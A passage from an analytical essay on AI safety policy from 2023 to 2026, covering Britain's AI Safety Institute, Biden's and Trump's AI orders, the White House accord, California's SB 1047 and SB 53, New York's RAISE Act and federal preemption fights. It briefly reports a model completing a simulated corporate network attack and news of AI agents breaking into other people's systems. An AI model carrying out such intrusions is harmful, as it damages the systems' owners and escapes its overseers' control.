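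The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and Hogarth recruited researchers from leading laboratories and universities. Yoshua Bengio and Christiano joined its advisory board. Official thinking had changed quickly since March, when a white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and said little about catastrophe. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

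Diplomats would have struggled to negotiate the declaration in public, so it is one of the better arguments for quiet work. But the insiders share the credit with people who warned about AI publicly. The pause letter appeared a week before the white paper. In May hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. British newspapers had been running stories about extinction for months when officials drafted the declaration.

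At Bletchley the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and several companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. The institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI to lead technical work. In May 2024 it published its testing software so that other researchers could use it.

Two months later Labour won a general election. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models. The new government kept the institute and its staff, and in 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, but the government never enacted the binding rules. Kraus notes that by August 2025 ministers were still putting off legislation, though they had published a plan about AI's opportunities.

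In February 2025 the British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", just after an international summit in Paris at which Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on AI ethics. It also announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kraus calls a retreat from a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. For people worried about catastrophe this was a small concession and possibly a useful one, because the institute dropped the subjects most likely to start a partisan dispute and kept its work on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

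The British institute supplies the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. In April it published tests of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, and found that the model could sometimes complete a long simulated attack on a corporate network, which no earlier model had done. The American centre gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), or about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

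### Whether the insiders made AI a party issue

The argument against the American insiders is that succeeding under one president could be enough to tie AI risk to his party. Neither party had a settled view of catastrophic AI risk before 2023. Advocates wanted to avoid a political fight, so they took technocratic proposals to whoever was in office, which happened to be the Biden administration. Biden adopted some of the proposals by executive order, which needs no votes from the other party. Republicans therefore had no hand in the policy and an obvious reason to attack it. This could lead to partisan coding, in which people come to identify an issue with one party, even if no advocate ever said anything partisan.

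On 2 December 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Trump promised to cancel it. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI", and that July the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recalls Vice President JD Vance telling the Paris summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

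Republican objections fit less well, because the compute threshold was seldom the main complaint. Trump coupled his promise with another to stop AI from censoring Americans, and the Republican platform said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Biden's very long order also covered equity, civil rights and workers' interests, so critics had plenty to quote. Kraus writes that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy, citing Senator Ted Cruz, who in April 2025 accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. Kraus also concedes that people sometimes use the phrase for work on misinformation or diversity.

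This suspicion predated the order: conservatives had been calling ChatGPT "woke" since early 2023, when hardly anyone outside government knew what the insiders were asking for. So the insiders did not create the suspicion, but their proposals went into a document that seemed to confirm it. They bear more responsibility for the complaint about overreach, because critics were objecting to rule by executive order under a national defence law, a method advocates had accepted.

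Many advocates accepted the executive order because they expected Congress to pass nothing for years and thought time was short. The order also gave official standing to the idea that companies should test models for catastrophic risks, and a firm that must report bad results has some incentive to avoid them. Critics inside AI policy reply that advocates should have refused to endorse anything without named supporters in both parties, and that a reporting rule reduced the risk too little to justify offending half of Congress. The critics are probably right that the benefit didn't justify the political damage. It was already clear in 2023 that a Republican might win the next election, so it was unwise to let the main achievement depend on an order that a new president could cancel with one signature.

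Britain had similar insiders working at the same time, sometimes on the same models, and neither of its main parties turned against them. Private access to one government therefore does not always make the other side hostile. But the British case doesn't show that private access played no part in the hostility toward the American insiders. The Conservatives, on the right, founded the British institute, and Labour, on the left, inherited it after campaigning for stricter rules than the Conservatives wanted. A closer test would be a body that Labour had founded and the Conservatives had taken over. The British institute also imposed no duties on companies, so an incoming government had little to repeal. And much of the British effort was public, with a chair known for a newspaper essay and a summit that heads of government attended in front of the world's press.

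The comparison is consistent with the narrower claim that insider work is likely to associate an issue with one party when that party alone adopts the proposals, attaches them to other disputed causes, and faces a rival party that makes a point of undoing its policies. Advocates could have changed at least the first condition by looking for Republican sponsors.

Some governments also lost interest in AI risk without any such party quarrel. In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind that ChatGPT runs on. About eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, Mistral, a new AI company in Paris, had raised €105 million from French and other investors. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who was a former minister and an early member of President Macron's party, warned that compliance costs "could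 kill Mistral". Kraus considers Trump the main influence on the wider retreat from safety but points out that the 2024 American election can't explain France's decision in 2023.

The French case supports the backlash claim better than anything in Washington does. The French government changed sides once it had a national company to protect, without anyone first associating AI risk with a foreign president. But France was resisting a law with real obligations, so the case doesn't show that companies would have fought voluntary testing as hard.

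### How far Republican opposition could be reversed

The most common reply to the charge is that Republican opposition to AI safety policy was weak, came from Biden's support for it, and would end when Republicans had their own reasons to act. An advocate who spoke with Republican staff in Congress in 2025 found them willing to discuss catastrophic risk and mostly waiting to learn the White House's position.

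Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how the Trump administration set out to free AI from government constraints but, fifteen months later, was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. It changed course because a new class of models, beginning with Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, could find security flaws very quickly. On 5 May, Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the American centre examine new systems before release.

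Trump then came close to signing an executive order on the subject but backed out. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the retreat to pressure from industry figures and adds that much of Trump's movement favours regulation. Less than two weeks later, senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not delay a framework indefinitely, and he signed an order on 2 June. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the final text differed little from the shelved one, except that the government would get access to new models 30 days before release instead of 90.

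| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Covered frontier models", above a threshold that federal agencies set |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Access to the model 30 days before release |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Main concern | Several dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Cyberattacks |
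| Who runs it | The Commerce Department | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency |

Neither order is clearly stronger. Biden could demand paperwork, while Trump's officials may examine the model itself, but only if the company agrees. Other parts of Trump's administration did use compulsion. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that amounted to a licensing regime and could later reach other laboratories. Licensing was among the boldest measures anyone asked Congress for in 2023.

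So a frightening product did more than any advocate to reverse Republican opposition to the policies. Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had described how advocates can prepare for such a moment. When governments are not interested in AI risk, they can offer measures that genuinely serve another goal, such as national security or crisis readiness, and keep plans for stricter rules until an incident makes politicians want them. The testing centre built in 2023 was useful in this way because it already had scientists and agreements with companies. Without it, the administration would have had to start from nothing after Mythos.

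Hostility towards particular people lasted longer. In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the official explanation that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post account that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, the administration was ready to use Anthropic's warnings about its model but would not employ one of its former staff. This is a serious problem for quiet work, because an expert with Burns's background would have been a natural choice for either institute in 2023.

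### What insiders still obtained

Congress has long used the annual defence bill to pass provisions that would not pass alone. The bill has to pass, it runs to thousands of pages, and few reporters read to the end. The version for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its members must consider systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. They must propose policies for adopting and governing such systems and for reducing the risks, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

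Another provision set up a team to write a common method for assessing the AI models the department uses, and a third called for security rules to protect the AI the Pentagon buys from theft, tampering and other threats. The bill also barred the department from using DeepSeek and some other Chinese AI. These provisions do not bind companies that don't sell to the military. But a Republican Congress had, with almost no dispute, told the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence, a request that would have sounded eccentric in 2021.

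Advocates got less from the same bill where large commercial interests were involved. Several AI policy groups supported a measure that would have made chipmakers offer their best processors to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against the measure, and the final text did not include it. Opponents of state AI laws also failed to get a ban on those laws into the bill, after a much more public fight.

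The executive branch became more secretive. Trump's June order told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials would share the details of their vetting system only with selected companies. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington policy group, praises the administration's efforts before objecting to a confidential process. Advocates had once preferred to keep technical rules away from the public, but by 2026 many of them were excluded from discussions that included the companies.

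The same secrecy affected the testing centre. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, protested in a letter to the two White House officials responsible. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) called the centre's team a trusted resource for AI companies, praised its reports on the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models, and asked that it be free to publish as far as possible. He was defending an institution that began under Biden, but he argued from competition with China and did not mention catastrophe.

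Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as director, lasted three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported his departure in July, and NIST's director took over temporarily. After Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. With $10 million a year and an acting director, the centre was too weak to refuse the move. ABC News found in November that it still had no permanent head and was no longer publishing. Some critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer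 to the president might bring it more money.

The largest private negotiation of 2026 produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before, where Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and talked with him. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before a White House lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Stan’s account relies on Gold and on Politico, which spoke to five people familiar with the meeting.

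In the one-page accord, companies promise strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties or timetable. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

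The accord included some ideas from advocates of AI safety, who had been asking for outside audits for years. The participant closest to their views was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as both a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent supporter of a slowdown. Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

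According to Culpepper's theory, executives should lose influence over an issue as the public pays more attention to it. Attention was very high in September 2026, after months of news about AI agents breaking into other people's systems, and Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. Public attention led politicians to ask for an agreement but did not determine who wrote it, and the people with a draft ready were those it would govern. In early November, ABC News reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor whether the companies were carrying out the agreement.

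## California's two bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

While the federal government relied on executive orders and voluntary agreements, California's legislature twice passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after a fight that drew in Elon Musk, Nancy Pelosi and the Hollywood actors' union. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had caused much less public argument. The two bills had the same author and faced the same governor and industry, so they seem to offer a rough natural experiment on whether quiet legislation does better. The comparison is rough because SB 53 was also far weaker than SB 1047.

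### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 began quietly. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Scott Alexander recalls that somebody asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way. He also quotes the New York Times, which traced the idea to "A.I. salons" that Wiener attended in San Francisco in 2023. The Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill with the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to build a public computing cluster.

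The text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in President Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little supervision. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and cloud companies would have had to identify customers renting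 enough computing power to train a covered model.

These duties were heavier than anything in Biden's order. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the state's attorney general sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. A court would judge whether the care was reasonable partly by comparing the developer's precautions with those of its rivals. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

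### How the fight became national

Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* counted more than 150 organisations and individuals against SB 1047, over three times as many as supported it. The opponents included Google, OpenAI, Meta and the mayor of San Francisco. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the bill rested on "science fiction fantasies". Anthropic had doubts about an early version, but after Wiener amended the bill, the company wrote to Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement.

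Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributed the national attention to SB 1047 to public fascination with the technology and to California's place in the industry and in American policy. Brice (2024) wrote in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have set a national standard in practice, because no company would build a separate model for Californians. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but that getting one would be "an uphill fight". Members of Congress from the Bay Area sided with the industry. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) describes their campaign as starting with Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat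 on the House science committee, and culminating with Pelosi.

Advocates did a good deal to publicise the fight, recruiting actors and publishing open letters. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran an unusually public campaign against the bill, and Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed it, thought investors had mobilised a whole network of AI companies. A forum post, *Why didn’t industry succeed in killing SB1047 [so far]?*, argued that companies which want to seem open to regulation prefer to kill bills quietly, and lose credibility when they have to do it in public. On that reading, the publicity was partly a sign that private lobbying had not worked, and advocates could not control whether their opponents campaigned publicly.

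A political fight can also attract a lot of publicity without being salient to voters. Opponents and supporters of the bill eventually agreed on a neutral poll question, and Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%, but the poll didn't measure how many of them would remember it at an election. Culpepper's theory is about what ordinary voters pay attention to, and SB 1047 may have been famous mainly among people who already had a stake in AI.

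### The veto and the expert group

SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting and rested on too little evidence about how AI was developing.

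Alexander thought this was nonsense, since opponents had demanded protection for small developers and nobody wanted a stricter bill that covered them. He overstated the point a little, because the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups later said they had argued in 2024 that small firms could build risky models. It is hard to know whether they wanted those firms regulated or would have objected wherever the bill drew the line. Alexander thought Newsom had vetoed the bill because he owed favours to its rich opponents, above all the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. The motive is plausible, but Alexander's sources were anonymous supporters of the bill who were in no position to prove it.

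Newsom made commitments in his veto message he could not easily drop. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He promised to work with the legislature and experts on an alternative.

On the same day, he announced a group of advisers, who became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes. Li had published an article attacking SB 1047 and had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, so the bill's supporters expected little from the group. It published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier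 AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

The result was friendlier to regulation than they had feared. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended that companies disclose how they manage risks, that outsiders evaluate models, that developers report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns even when no one has broken a law. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about the dangers of smoking. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that these recommendations mostly mirrored the bill Newsom had just vetoed, except that they barely covered legal liability. That exception is large, because without liability and the power to stop a release, SB 1047 would have been mainly a disclosure law.

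### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next bill was more or less a disclosure law. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis prepared two days before the final vote, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has revenue above $500 million a year must publish a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The state sets no standard for the contents, but the company must follow its own document. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller companies that reach the computing threshold have lighter duties.

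| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models or companies covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, testing, yearly audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
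| Power to stop a release | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Lawsuits by the state for failing to take reasonable care | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
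| Opponents on record | More than 150 | 9 |
| Publicity | National and international coverage, open letters, celebrities | Less public argument, with most lobbying in private |

The largest fine under SB 53 is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the whole law. The law's supporters rely more on the information it produces than on its fines. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents it as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence, although Singer was also a lead writer of the expert report. Transformer adds that once companies publish their safety practices, judges could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits. If that happens, some of SB 1047's liability may return through ordinary court cases.

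SB 53 had been stronger in the summer. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started only in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and removed protection for contractors who report dangers. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report the theft of a model, whereas SB 53 makes the theft reportable as unauthorised access only once it has led to someone's injury or death.

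San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* investigated these late changes and had trouble finding out who had asked for them. A legislative committee withheld its communications with Wiener's office under a legal exemption, and in November Wiener indicated that he could not recall key details. This is a drawback of quiet lawmaking for advocates. They had kept the bill out of the headlines, and hardly anyone was watching when its enforcement provisions were removed.

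### Why Newsom signed this one

Lower visibility is the explanation most favourable to quiet work, and some evidence supports it. Transformer reported that companies were mostly taking their complaints to Wiener's office, whereas in 2024 they had made them in opinion pieces. In September 2025 the bill had more than 50 supporters and nine listed opponents, four of which would have accepted it with amendments. But the nine are a poor measure of the resistance, because they were trade groups that spoke for many companies, including some that stayed silent themselves. The newsletter Project Liberty quotes Politico on "behind-the-scenes blow-ups and last-minute interventions".

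The technology industry was still interested in Sacramento. *Big Tech Joins Big Oil As Big CA Politics Spenders* (Pasadena Now, 2026) puts its spending on California politics in 2025 at $39 million. While the AI bills were pending, technology companies and investors also set up political funds with a combined $200 million, according to Wolffe's *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*. Much of the lobbying in 2025 was about companion chatbots, as *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes, which is partly why the fight over SB 53 was quieter.

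The two bills did about equally well among legislators. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. Publicity had not stopped SB 1047 in the legislature. The outcomes differed because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that he publicly promoted the second bill as a blueprint for other states.

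SB 53's weaker content explains more, because it can account for the quiet as well as the signature. A company has little reason to pay for a public campaign against rules it mostly follows already. Newsom's other decisions that autumn fit this explanation too. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed AB 1064, a strict bill on children's use of companion chatbots. *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), from Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, described a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign against it. A milder chatbot bill that required protocols for suicidal users became law. A CalMatters review published by LAist found the same pattern with data centers, where bills to make companies disclose their water and power use failed and one that only let regulators look into it passed. These subjects got very different amounts of attention, but in each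 the milder version survived.

Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who later advised the Trump White House on AI, had more or less predicted this. In a passage Alexander reproduces, written just after the veto, Ball suggested splitting the bill and trying audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. SB 53 combined transparency with whistleblower protection but dropped audits. Shortly before it passed, Ball put the chance that Newsom would sign it by the end of September at about 75%.

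The companies' circumstances had also changed by September 2025, when most of the leading developers, though not Meta, had signed a European code of practice that already committed them to writing safety frameworks. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed that code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It got part of this, since SB 53 lets the state accept federal rules that are at least as strict. Anthropic told the legislature that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work in order to compete. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, while trade groups that some of these companies belonged to kept attacking it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

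The expert report was more useful as political cover than as a draft of the law. It gave Newsom something he had said was missing in 2024, and he would have looked odd rejecting the advice of a panel he had chosen himself. But legislators removed audits although the experts had stressed independent evaluation. They also kept a revenue threshold although the experts had cautioned against using company size to decide who is covered, and the Chamber of Commerce quoted that warning back to them.

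### Whether the quiet success needed the loud failure

The report existed because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he promised an alternative in his veto message because the bill had made doing nothing look irresponsible. SB 1047's contribution to SB 53 through the report is documented. It is harder to show that SB 53 also benefited from looking moderate by comparison. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a movement's bolder demands make its other demands seem reasonable. The best evidence is Anthropic's letter of support, in which the company praised SB 53 for avoiding the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The Assembly's analysts made the same comparison in their opening paragraph. Neither shows that Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 if he had seen it first.

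Some AI bills became law in 2024 without any such preparation. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* lists several that were narrower than SB 1047 and had much less publicity, including one requiring companies to supply tools for detecting AI-generated material. A modest disclosure bill on catastrophic risk might have become law too. But catastrophe was a stranger subject than fake pictures, and the companies had less practice then at writing safety frameworks. A year of argument then made legislators familiar with the idea. On balance, SB 1047's public failure probably helped, mainly by committing the governor to do something, but investors also learned from it to organise against the next bill.

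### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a third case, with a stronger bill and less national attention than SB 1047. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was soon running for Congress. The act required safety protocols, yearly reviews and incident reports within 72 hours, and it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts the developer of a $100 million model would have faced under SB 1047.

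Governor Kathy Hochul did not act until December. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it soon afterwards, and Hochul used this practice to propose a complete rewrite. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), her draft replaced the original text with something very close to SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, then agreed on a compromise with Bores. City & State (2025) described the outcome as the California law with a few changes to strengthen it.

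Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump ordered an effort to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also created an office inside New York's financial regulator to oversee developers, which California lacks. The Senate approved the amendments by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027.

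RAISE, which had much of SB 1047's force, got through New York's legislature without becoming a national cause, and Governor Hochul then cut it down to roughly what California had accepted in SB 53. This counts against the view that SB 1047 failed because it was loud, since New York's legislators were quieter and still could not keep the release ban or the large fines. But RAISE is not an independent test, because Hochul already had SB 53 as a ready-made alternative. If California had passed nothing, she might have signed something stronger or vetoed the bill outright.

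The three bills do count against the strong version of the backlash claim, which holds that what advocates demand makes little difference to the opposition they face. OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047 but tolerated SB 53. Opposition shrank when advocates demanded less, though some of it simply continued in private, and trade groups objected to every version. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which backed both California bills, told Transformer that some opponents were "just never going to be happy".

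Low-profile legislation on AI risk was therefore still possible in 2025, at least in two Democratic states and for rules close to what the companies already did. Nobody has shown that such legislation could create liability or a power to stop a release. There is no example of a state where advocates asked for disclosure first, without an earlier bill like SB 1047, or of a governor deciding on a strong, little-known bill without a weaker text to copy.

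## The federal fight over state AI laws and the 2026 elections

Companies that disliked state AI laws could also ask Congress to override them with a federal law, which is known as preemption. The industry's allies in Congress first tried this in May 2025, before California or New York had a law on catastrophic risk. After that attempt failed, investors and executives paid for a network of political groups to influence the 2026 elections, and people who wanted stronger rules built a rival network. This is the largest organised conflict over AI policy so far, so if the backlash claim is true, there should be evidence for it here.

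### From a ten-year moratorium to a narrower bill

The first federal attempt to block state AI laws was a clause in the Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years. A later Senate version would have required states to stop enforcing these laws to get their share of a $42 billion federal broadband fund, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which recounts the campaign against the clause from the Democrats' side.

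Much of the opposition came from public officials. StateScoop reports that more than 260 legislators from all 50 states warned of losing protection against harms such as deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination, and that 40 state attorneys general called the proposal "irresponsible". Inside Privacy reports that 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was worried about child safety and privacy, and her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Ted Cruz, the clause's main advocate in the Senate, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during the last long voting session, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

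That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted for removal after his deal fell through, and PBS quotes him as saying the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He blamed, among others, China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI". PBS does not mention any AI risk group among them.

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives much of the credit to Blackburn and to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large podcast audience. Senators thought the two spoke for a real popular dislike of the clause. Leicht says the campaign group PauseAI contributed very little by comparison. He opposes mass campaigns on AI risk and so had a reason to play down PauseAI's role, but the letters from state officials support his account, since they were mostly about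 harms people were already suffering.

Republicans tried again that November to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but could not get a ban into the annual defence bill. In December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court. He could not repeal them himself, so the industry still needed Congress to override them.

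In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models and, in return, given the largest developers federal duties on catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all objected. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

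The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and then introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists three sponsors from each party in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to an announcement on Capitol Releases, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. The revision would also override less state law, which helped win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and complained that employees would have no channel for reporting violations.

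| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement for ten years, or five under the compromise | Senate removed it |
| November and December 2025 | Language for the defence bill | No enforcement | Left out of the bill |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Federal lawsuits against them | Signed, but could not repeal any law |
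| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | No rules on developing models for three years | Sponsors revised it |
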